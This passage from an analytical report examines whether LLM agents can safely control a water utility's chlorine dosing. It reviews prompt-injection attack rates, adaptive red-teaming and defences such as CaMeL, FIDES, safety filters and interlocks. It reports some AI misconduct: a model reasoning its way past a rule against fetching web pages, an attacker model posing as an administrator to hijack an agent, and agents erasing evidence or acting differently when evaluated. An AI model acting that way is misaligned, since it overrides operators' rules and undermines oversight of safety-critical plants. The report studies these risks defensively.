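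Targeted training has worked better for some models than for others. Meta trained SecAlign-70B to resist prompt injection and entered it in the public competition, where it was among the open-weight models, which were generally less robust. Google's models improved considerably from one generation to the next. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. A model's family therefore helps predict its robustness but doesn't determine it.

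### Does reasoning first help?

A model that reasons before acting has a chance to notice that an instruction came from an email. The replayed attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it. Reasoning helped Sonnet 5 proportionally more in computer use, where the share of successful attempts dropped from 6.04% to 2.25%.

Reasoning made Opus 4.8 harder to hijack in coding, where the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 17.44% to 7.03%, but easier to hijack in the browser, where it rose from 17.8% to 31.5%. Reasoning made little difference to Opus 5 on any of the three tasks, and the model did very slightly better without it on two of them.

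One possible explanation is that a model can also use its reasoning to justify breaking a rule. During Anthropic's internal use of a near-final Opus 5, one instance had instructions not to fetch web pages with a certain command. It mentioned the rule in its reasoning, argued that the rule would be absurd if it applied, and used the command. Nobody was attacking the model, but an attacker could put a similar argument in a web page. A utility would have to test its agent with reasoning on and off, using the kinds of text the agent reads.

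### The attacks that remain

Attacks that work on more capable models tend to work on other models too. Only 44 of the replayed attacks had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. In one attack template, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a special control panel. With only small changes, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

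This limits the value of having two companies' models check each other. A second model looked useful in the simulated nuclear plant that Lee and colleagues tested, where no recorded session defeated all four models. But the competition results suggest that a message that beats the strongest model available has roughly an even chance or better of beating the other one. The second model protects best against weaker attacks, which the first would probably have resisted anyway.

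A buyer also has to know which model will answer. Anthropic's Fable models pass some requests to an older model when a misuse safeguard is triggered. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) found that every successful attack in tests of Fable 5.1 was on this fallback model. Fable 5.2 still falls back to Opus 4.8 (thezvi, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In the browser tests without added safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more than eight times as often as attacks on Opus 5.

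Anthropic chose this design because a less capable model can do less damage if someone misuses it for hacking. The company judged that Opus 5 with the same fallback was safer overall than Opus 5 alone. But a water utility's agent might read firewall logs and security warnings all day. If these set off the safeguard, the older model would handle the material in which an attacker is likely to hide instructions.

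Software around the model can make the differences between models much smaller. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, no attack in the 129 browser environments succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, although nearly 30% of attempts on Mythos 5 had succeeded without them. If the environments were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of similar environments where such attacks could work. None of the environments contained a chlorine controller, so the bound doesn't cover one.

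## Stronger attackers and wider authority

A defence can stop every attack on a test list and still fail against someone who has studied it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises based on how the target responds. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

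The defences worked in quite different ways. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text in the prompt so that the model can recognise its source and ignore instructions inside it. Prepared attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95%. Against Meta's SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, prepared attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive ones 96%. Adaptive attacks got past three of four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time without the user's request, and treats any action that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. Attacks designed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and attacks designed with full knowledge of it 95%, so keeping the design secret would have helped only a little.

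These percentages don't estimate the odds that a utility faces, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail, not what resources an attack would require. They think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers, but conclude that testing can show that a defence is broken and cannot show that it is robust. When an automated attacker made no progress against the model trained in *RAISED* (2026), the researchers declined to report this as evidence of robustness, because the search never received a signal it could use to improve.

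### One defender, four attackers

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how much a model's resistance depends on who attacks it. They wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent reads one piece of hostile text while working on a user's request. In one, the user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it record a blood pressure reading.

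The target actions were deliberately harmless. A model may refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft, even if it hasn't noticed that the order came from the wrong source. Harmless actions remove that clue. This makes the test more relevant to a water works, where slightly lowering a chlorine target is routine and dangerous only in certain conditions.

The attacks came from an automated search run by a language model. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each defender resisted the first 150 attempts. The attackers become more capable from left to right:

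| Defender | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
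| Mean | 42 | 42 | 39 | 23 |

Argon resisted every attack from the three weaker models, but only 87% of attacks from another copy of itself. When the attacker could make 320 attempts, Argon resisted 66%. Mean resistance across the seven defenders fell from 42% to 23%, with almost all of the drop coming against the strongest attacker. The three Flash models performed similarly.

The model in each row did not change. If a utility had installed Gemini 3.7 Flash and kept that version, the model's resistance would have fallen from 79% to 31% because the attacking model had improved. Installing a new version makes the reliability evidence in a safety case out of date, but keeping the old version leaves the system more vulnerable as attackers improve.

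The table shows that defence has improved faster than attack within the Gemini family. When each model faced an equally capable attacker, resistance was 17% for 3.6 Flash, 82% for 3.7, 73% for 3.8 and 87% for Argon. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for jailbreaks in more than 600 attacker-target pairings. More capable models were better attackers and harder targets, and attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

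Persistence helped the attacker too. If every attempt on Argon had the same independent chance of success, a resistance of 87% after 150 attempts would become

0.87^(320/150) ≈ 74%

after 320. The observed figure was 66%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, later attempts added less than this kind of calculation predicts. Here they added at least as much, possibly because the search made use of its earlier failures. With only 100 scenarios, the difference between 74% and 66% could be chance, but the attacker showed no sign of running out of ideas.

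### What a real attacker would lack

Kurakin and colleagues tested the models without Google's other defences and switched off the safety classifiers that might have stopped Gemini from helping an attacker. The attacker in their tests also received a score after every attempt, whereas someone who emails a waterworks usually can't see whether the dose changed, and every failed email might alert the staff.

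In a smaller trial, the researchers left the defences of Google's commercial service on. GLM-5.3, a weaker attacker, hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. This rate was much lower than in the main experiment, but the attacker, scenarios and number of attempts also differed, so the trial can't show how much the extra defences contributed.

Attackers may also lack a strong enough model. Argon resisted about 97% to 100% of attacks from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, ETH Zurich, 2026) found that one type of attack prepared on small open models almost never worked on GPT-5. Models with safety training sometimes refused to write attacks, and some wrote one that warned the target not to trust it. But with GPT-5 as the attacker instead of GPT-5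 Mini, the success rate of reusable attacks on GPT-5 rose from 0.4% to 4.7%. The protection therefore weakens as attackers gain access to stronger models.

Other tests suggest that a strong automated search can still miss weaknesses. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, cite a case in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker kept to a single technique. The general search could have used that technique throughout and evidently didn't use it enough. They express the problem as an inequality:

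lowest resistance among the techniques tested ≥ lowest resistance among all techniques

A test puts attacker and defender on equal terms only if it includes the most effective attack technique. In Damianakis and Psounis's experiments, no single attack method beat Claude Haiku 5.5 in more than 6 of 97 scenarios. That is encouraging, but they warn that such figures neither estimate real-world risk nor set an upper limit on what other attackers could achieve.

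### Training defenders against a strong attacker

Developers can use a capable attacker before criminals have one. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI built the attacking model that it used to train GPT-5.6. The method, self-play, is a repeated game:

1. The software picks an ordinary task, such as searching a company's files, and a harmful goal, such as leaking private data.
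2. The attacker changes one limited part of what the defender will read. It can try out several versions before submitting one.
3. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender earns one if it resists and finishes the original task, so refusing everything doesn't pay.
4. The software adjusts both models to make rewarded behaviour more likely, and the game starts again.

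In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. OpenAI therefore trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. The training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning behind a recent GPT-5 model, making it the largest publicly described safety training run of its kind at the time.

In an exercise based on Gray Swan's 2025 competition, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time, and each generation since GPT-5.3 had resisted them better than the one before. None of the competition's human-written attacks worked on GPT-5.6.

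Resistance was lower on attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI had excluded from training. It rose above 50% on all of them and reached 89% on one. Grading errors and ambiguous cases prevent any model from scoring 100% on some of these tests, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. These results are the most relevant to a water works, because a chlorine controller is probably unlike most of the training tasks. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved".

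GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and to cancel another customer's order. An attacker who knew which model a water works used could practise in a similar way, and the staff would never see the failed attempts.

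Google also aims to find new attacks on the AI in its Workspace office software, through its own and outside testing, and to deploy defences against them before real attackers use them. Developers have an advantage because they can attack a model before releasing it and have more computing power than most criminals. But training protects best against the kinds of attack it includes. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers added attacks based on two templates to a model's training. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

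### More to read and more to control

Even if developers stay ahead, a lower attack success rate doesn't guarantee fewer hijacks. The number also depends on how much hostile text an agent reads:

hijacks per year = items read per day × 365 × share that are hostile × attack success rate

Suppose a large utility's agent reads 5,000 emails, web pages and other items from outside each day. One in 10,000 is hostile, and 0.2% of the hostile ones succeed, which is the rate for a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The other figures are invented for illustration. The utility can then expect

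5,000 × 365 × 0.0001 × 0.002 ≈ 0.37

hijacks a year, or about one every three years.

The utility then buys a model that is ten times harder to hijack. Because the new model is also faster and more useful, the utility lets it read twenty times as much. The expected number becomes

100,000 × 365 × 0.0001 × 0.0002 = 0.73

The model is much safer per message, but the utility now expects twice as many hijacks. This assumes that the extra material is as hostile as the old. The number of hijacks could fall if most of the extra material came from instruments that no outsider could reach, or rise well above 0.73 if the larger system attracted more attackers.

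More capable models also tend to receive more tools and more authority. A hijacked agent that only drafts replies to customers can embarrass the utility, but one that sets chlorine targets can make the water unsafe, and one that also controls the valves and orders the chemicals can do so in more ways. If an agent reads twenty times as much and each hijack does ten times as much harm, the attack success rate has to fall 200-fold to keep the expected harm the same. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, that rate fell by a factor of 2.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark and about 13 in Anthropic's coding tests.

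A utility may still have good reasons to let an agent read more sources. Written weather warnings, for example, helped the sewer agents start their pumps before the rain. But for each source it connects, the utility has to weigh the benefit against the added exposure to attack, and a better score for the model isn't enough to decide this.

### Attack success rates and failure rates

An attack success rate measures something different from a failure rate. Converting 0.37 hijacks a year into about 4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour therefore does not show that the agent is only four times too unreliable for SIL 1.

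Part of the difference comes from how success is counted. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) point out that many attack success rates count the goals an attacker reached, not the individual attempts that worked. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 392 attempts will reach the goal 98% of the time. The researchers criticise a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%, because the first had 392 attempts per goal and the second had one.

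Grading errors can matter even more when success is rare. Suppose attacks succeed 0.2% of the time, and the grading program catches every success but also counts 1% of failures as successes. The measured rate will be about 1.2%, and about five out of six reported successes will be mistakes. A grader that misses real successes would instead make the model look safer than it is.

The main difference is that an attacker chooses the inputs, and better counting can't remove it. The 3/n rule works because testers draw their cases at random from the conditions they expect in service. Suppose an agent mishandles one email in a billion. A random test of three million emails would almost certainly find no failure and would correctly support an upper bound of one in a million for ordinary mail. But an attacker who discovers the wording that triggers the failure can send it every day, and the agent will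 fail every time. The danger depends on how hard that wording is to find, which random testing doesn't measure.

Adaptive testing measures how often attacks succeed only for the attackers used in the test. Argon resisted attacks by Gemini 3.8 Flash in all 100 scenarios. By the 3/n rule, that supports an upper bound of 3% on the share of similar scenarios in which the same attacker would succeed. When Argon was the attacker, it succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios within the same number of attempts.

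For a related reason, a clean service record is weak evidence that a model is secure. Ten years without a hijack may mean only that nobody tried, whereas ten years without a breakdown is evidence that a pump is reliable, because pumps wear out whether or not anyone attacks them. The rate of attacks can also rise suddenly, for example during a war, or when a thousand plants adopt the same model and a message that can hijack it becomes far more valuable.

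Attackers can also time their attacks. Engineers estimate how often a bad dose will reach the taps by multiplying how often the controller fails by how often the shut-off fails. This assumes that the controller is no more likely to fail when the shut-off is out of order. An attacker who learned from a maintenance ticket that the shut-off valve was under repair could send the hostile email before it was fixed, and the estimate would then be far too low.

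## Designs that limit what a language model can do

Supporters of LLM control have a good answer to much of this evidence, which is that a simpler component can keep the model's worst outputs from reaching the plant. Engineers then have to verify only that component, rather than prove that the model is reliable or that no attacker can hijack it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of protection because testing and verification before installation cannot cover every condition that a learned controller will meet.

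### Backup controllers and safety filters

In runtime assurance, a simple, verified component checks or overrides a complex, unverified one while the plant is running. In the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller normally runs the plant, and a monitor switches to a much simpler safe controller when the plant nears an unsafe state. Engineers originally used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). At the water works, the language model could choose the dose, with the ordinary fixed-target dosing rule as the safe controller. Tian and colleagues' sewer agents have a similar fallback.

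*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that a simple backup is also less likely than a second copy of the model to share the model's faults. For example, a dosing rule that doesn't process text can't repeat the model's mistake in interpreting an email.

The monitor has to act before the residual reaches its limit, because by then it may be too late to recover. Suppose the treated water passes through a tank where the residual must not fall below 0.20 mg/L. A storm can start at any time and last up to six hours. During a storm, organic matter uses up 0.20 mg/L every hour, and the pump can add at most 0.15 mg/L. Even with the pump at full power, the residual falls by 0.05 mg/L an hour, or 0.30 mg/L over a six-hour storm. The tank therefore needs at least 0.50 mg/L whenever a storm might start.

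Now suppose the residual is 0.58 and the model requests no chlorine for the next hour. If a storm starts, the residual will be 0.38 after that hour. This is well above 0.2, so a program that checked only the limit would allow the request. But five more hours of storm would bring the residual down to 0.13, even at full power. A safety filter looks ahead and changes the request as little as possible. Here it would raise the dose from 0 to 0.07 mg/L, which is just enough:

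0.58 + 0.07 − 0.20 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.20

The filter keeps the plant in a set of states, S, from which a safe action always exists. For every state x in S, there must be an available action u such that

next state f(x, u, w) is in S, for every disturbance w that the engineers allow for

For processes that change continuously, Du and Chan describe a version that uses a control barrier function, h. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The filter accepts an action only if

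rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α(h) shrinks to zero as the plant approaches the edge. If α(h) is 0.1 × h per minute, for example, the safety margin can shrink by no more than about a tenth each minute, so it never reaches zero. Among the actions that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the model's request.

Both designs have drawbacks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) notes that filters can cause chattering, where corrections switch rapidly back and forth. A Simplex monitor can leave the advanced controller in charge only where engineers have certified that the backup could recover. If they can certify only a small region, the monitor will often switch to the backup unnecessarily, and the plant will lose much of the benefit of the model. The researchers tested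 a Simplex design on a path-following robot, in simulation and on real hardware. The design kept the robot safe when they introduced faults and when a learned controller was driving.

Runtime assurance also reduces the problem of model updates. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) cites a form of Simplex for controllers whose internals are unavailable. The proof covers the backup, the monitor and the plant, so it remains valid when the utility installs a new version of the model.

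The proof applies only when its assumptions hold, though. An eight-hour storm would take the tank from 0.50 to 0.10 mg/L, and an analyser stuck at 0.58 would make the filter's calculations meaningless. The filter also checks only safety, so it would let the model waste chlorine all year as long as the residual stayed in the safe set.

Some checks concern evidence and authority instead of physics. Misra and colleagues built a test in which a model submits a structured record of its proposed action, its diagnosis, the evidence it used and a fallback. Software then checks whether the record is complete, whether the evidence is valid, whether the model understood the hazard correctly and whether it has the authority to act. The software also simulates the consequences. A proposal that fails any of these checks is ineligible, however well it does on the others. "Hold", "verify" and "escalate"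 count as valid actions, and a model can't gain authority by arguing that it needs more.

The checks would catch a model that correctly diagnosed a storm but based its dose on readings from an analyser under repair. The first release covers only a chemical reactor and a distillation column, and it evaluates models offline rather than protecting a live plant. People also have to write the rules for each plant, so the checks can miss anything the rules omit.

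### Interlocks and the arithmetic of layers

An interlock, such as the automatic shut-off at the water works, is simpler than either of these designs. If it is hard-wired, no software can change its threshold or override its valve, so a hijacked model can't switch it off. To guard against overdoses, it would also have to respond when the residual is too high.

Suppose the model requests a dangerous dose once in two years, and the interlock fails on 5 in 1,000 demands. If the two failures are independent,

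hazard rate = 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 per year

Badly treated water therefore reaches the town about once in 400 years. If the utility's target is 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years, it needs to make this 25 times rarer. It could use a model that requests a dangerous dose only once in 50 years, or an interlock that fails on 2 in 10,000 demands. It could also add another independent layer that misses no more than one dangerous request in 25, such as a filter with its own analyser.

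Independence matters a great deal in this calculation. Suppose that one dangerous request in 50 happens because an analyser is stuck at a normal reading, and the interlock uses the same analyser. These cases alone would add

0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 hazards per year

which is four times the original estimate. The interlock therefore needs its own sensor, wiring and valve, and the model must not have permission to recalibrate that sensor.

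The calculation also assumes that the plant rarely needs the interlock. If the plant needs it more than once a year, the hourly limits in IEC 61508 apply instead. These limits are stricter because many faults stay hidden until the equipment is tested or needed.

Suppose this interlock breaks once in 100 years on average, and staff test it every year. A fault then stays hidden for about six months on average, so the interlock is out of order 0.5% of the time. This would account for the 5 failures in 1,000 demands. If the model requests a dangerous dose every week, however, the next request will nearly always come before the next test, so almost every interlock fault will let badly treated water through. This will happen about once in 100 years, which is 100 times the target rate, and the annual test will no longer help much. The same equipment falls from SIL 2 to SIL 1, because 0.01 failures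 per year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The result is worse if the valve sticks at random on 5 in 1,000 demands, no matter how recently anyone tested it. Weekly requests would then cause an accident about every four years. Even if the interlock worked every time, it would cut off the town's water every week. The controller therefore needs to be reliable even with an interlock.

A lock-out would help by taking control away from the model after one interlock trip until a person had found the cause. The Great Lakes standards similarly forbid unattended plants to restart themselves. A lock-out would also stop an attacker from reusing a successful email every hour until the interlock happened to fail.

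### Separating instructions from data

Filters and interlocks limit the harm from a bad command, whatever caused it. Other designs are meant to prevent a stranger's email from producing such a command.

Milder defences make attacks less successful, but not enough for use in a plant. Nguyen and colleagues tested defences against attacks with an average success rate of 58.2%. Adding a separate safety classifier reduced the rate only to about 44%. Stricter instructions in the prompt reduced it to 14.3%, but had uneven effects on how well the models did their ordinary work.

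A system called CaMeL uses the structure of the software instead. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, the work has three steps:

1. A privileged model receives the operator's request and writes a plan. It never reads any outside text.
2. A quarantined model reads the outside text and extracts the information that the plan needs. It has no tools.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan, keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every command.

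At the water works, the plan might be to count the emails that report a smell and raise the chlorine target by 0.1 mg/L only if there are more than five. An instruction in an email to halve the dose would have no effect, because the plan has no such step. In the attack on Google's assistant, however, the model that chose the actions also read the calendar event titles. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable share of the tasks.

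An attacker could still send six false complaints and make the plant raise its target. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering, because false data selects one of the paths already in the plan. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one attack, the agent clicked on an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice, which opened the attacker's website. Another attack altered an advertisement's pixels so that a second model, used to check the first one's answer, also accepted the false result.

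In this adaptation, the protection made the agent less useful. The planner can't look at the screen, so it has to prepare for everything it might find there. Its plans averaged about 41 commands and 40 branches, compared with 5 commands and 4 branches in AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues report that the protected system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the figure was 28%. The first-attempt figure is more relevant to a plant, which can't try five doses and keep the best. The design also used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

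A water works would probably lose less, since it has a few well-defined commands instead of a screen full of unpredictable windows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a weakness in CaMeL's plans, which use a restricted form of the programming language Python whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. Engineers could avoid this by writing a much smaller language for a plant, with commands only for reading instruments, counting reports and proposing targets.

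Information-flow control applies a similar idea to each piece of data. The software labels the operator's request as trusted and an email as untrusted. Anything the model derives from both is also untrusted. Before each command runs, a program checks the labels and blocks any important action that untrusted data could have influenced.

Taken literally, this rule would stop emails from affecting the dose at all, so FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), allows a controlled exception. An isolated model reads the emails but can answer only in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An attacker can influence which answer it gives but can't insert a command. If engineers have checked that the plant is safe with either answer, a false one does limited harm. This checking gets harder as questions are added, because ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations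 of answers.

In the AgentDojo tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. None succeeded when FIDES enforced its rules. The tests did not use the fixed answer formats. With nobody attacking, the two agents completed these shares of their tasks:

| Simulated setting | Ordinary agent | FIDES with rules enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
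| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Team chat | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes in using the system. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and current models would probably do better. But some of the blocked tasks involved following instructions in an untrusted file, which the rules should prevent. An operator who told the agent to do whatever a contractor's maintenance note recommended would run into the same restriction, and a more capable model wouldn't remove it.

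Someone also has to assign the labels correctly. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes in real software, including a coding assistant that treats everything in a company's private files as trusted. A plant that did the same with its maintenance tickets would trust every contractor who could file one. Some versions are slow, which limits their use in agents that must respond quickly, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), but an hourly chlorine target leaves plenty of time.

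### Human approval

Many designs leave the final decision to a person. This can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion in place of one's own judgement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was there.

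*Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for automation bias. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Language models can have a similar effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors using a language model showed automation bias when its advice was wrong.

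These percentages come from mammogram reading, so they don't apply directly to a water works operator. But if an operator caught 45.5% of the model's dangerous requests, requiring approval would cut the hazard rate by a factor of only about 1.8. To cut it by the missing factor of 25, the operator could miss no more than 4% of those requests.

The number of routine approvals makes this harder. If the model proposes a chlorine target every hour and one in 1,000 is dangerous, the operator will approve correct targets for about six weeks, on average, between dangerous ones. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they do worst. Approval also gives no protection when the model should propose a change but doesn't, for example because it failed to detect a storm.

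Better design can make an operator's approval more useful. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but help when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. A second analyser on the operator's screen would make checking easier. People also rely less on the AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation, though they tend to like such systems less. The operator could write down a target before seeing the model's, and a large difference would trigger a second look.

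Another approach is to use information-flow control to request the operator's approval only when a command breaks a rule, so the operator can review a few unusual cases instead of 24 routine ones a day. Du and Chan describe conformal prediction, a statistical method for passing a decision to a person when the model's uncertainty is too high. Engineers set the uncertainty threshold using past cases with known answers, so the method's guarantee may fail in a storm unlike any of those cases.

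Developers also use one model to monitor another, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

### When no simple check is enough

A series of permitted actions can do harm even if each one is harmless. A program that limits each change in the chlorine target to 0.05 mg/L would allow twelve reductions in a row, taking the target from 0.8 to 0.2 mg/L. Joo and Kim's software guarded against this by limiting the total change. A safety filter also guards against it, because it checks where the chlorine residual is heading rather than the size of each step.

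Combinations of different actions are harder to catch. An agent might mark an analyser as under maintenance, which silences its alarm, then lower the target to the permitted minimum and postpone the operator's visit. A filter that tracks only the residual would allow all three. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on approval for LLM agents, is named after this problem. FIDES could be extended to check the whole history of actions, but people would still have to specify which combinations to forbid. With 50 commands, there are 125,000 sequences of three. It is easier to remove the agent's permission to silence alarms or change staff schedules.

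For some systems, no one can write down a safe set. In traffic, a car's safety depends on what other drivers will do. If the filter is designed for everything they could physically do, almost no position near another car counts as safe, and the car can hardly move. If it is designed only for sensible driving, its guarantee fails when another driver isn't sensible. A filter can still enforce a speed limit or a minimum distance, which would prevent some crashes.

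Medicine has the same difficulty. An infusion pump can block a tenfold overdose, but a normal dose may kill a patient with an unrecorded allergy. In combat, the safety of an action may depend on whether the people in a building are soldiers or civilians, which no sensor measures directly. Du and Chan note that neural networks can learn safety certificates for systems too complicated for handwritten ones, and that engineers can sometimes verify the learned certificates before use. These certificates help with complicated motion, but not with deciding what counts as harm.

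Finally, many designs assume that the plant can stop safely. A water works can prepare for a shutdown by keeping treated water in reserve. Other systems still need active control after they stop. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat and needs cooling, and a patient whose ventilator stops needs another way to breathe.

An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup has to be able to fly and land it. Engineers would demand the same evidence for this backup as for an ordinary flight controller. The language model can then save fuel or choose a better route, but engineers still have to build and certify a controller that works without it.

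## What regulators, armed forces and developers allow

A utility may have to install these protections, depending on who regulates it and whose model it buys. Security agencies, legislators, safety regulators, defence ministries and developers have all written rules or advice, but they disagree about what makes a language model dangerous.

### Advice from the security agencies

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI in operational technology. In a table of risks, they write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in an industrial plant, and because a model that hallucinates gives operators false information to act on. They add that automated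 decisions may change over time, and that linking actions more tightly makes it easier for one failure to cause others.

The agencies don't define "safety decision". They use "safety" to mean physical safety, and one of their examples of equipment that can harm people is a system that delivers chemical agents. The term could therefore be read broadly to include choosing a chlorine target, which would mean an LLM shouldn't do it, or narrowly to include only the shut-off's operation. The narrow reading fits other passages better, because in them the agencies assume that AI will sometimes control equipment.

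For those cases, the agencies advise plant owners to limit AI control that has no human in the loop. Problems can escalate before operators notice them, so engineers should build in points where a person has to step in. A safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state could trigger this intervention. Staff should also practise checking the AI against other instruments or their own senses. At the water works, an operator could test the residual by hand before accepting a lower target.

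The advice on failsafes is more demanding. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and owners should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform to trigger the switch. Emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI.

The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access to the plant's network. Where data goes to business networks, they recommend one-way transfer. If the water works applied this strictly, the model could receive every chlorine reading but couldn't send anything back, so a hijacked model couldn't command the pump. The model also couldn't supervise the chlorine loop, so the utility could use it only for advice.

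Under the guidance, owners should check whether an established technology would do the job before buying AI. If they buy AI, they should ask suppliers to disclose where it sits in their products, let the owner switch it off, and report any sign that it can give improper advice. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) condensed the guidance into six measures, including failsafes and human involvement in critical decisions, but left out the sentence about LLMs.

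The agencies state that following the document is voluntary, but an investigator could still ask a utility why it had ignored the advice.

On 30 April 2026, six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued follow-up guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) goes further than the earlier guidance by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. The agencies wrote mainly about office computing, but giving an office agent permission to change a chlorine target would clearly go against their advice.

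The agencies give examples of agents doing harm within their permissions. In one, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has the write access to do both, so it does, and the evidence disappears. In another, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. If so, 3,000 clean trials would not show how the model behaves in actual use.

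In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published further advice, this time on agents in cyber defence. It recommends monitoring the agents live and having a way to interrupt or halt them.

### Europe regulates the model and its use separately

According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the EU AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A language model used at a waterworks can therefore be subject to two sets of duties, which fall on different companies and start at different times.

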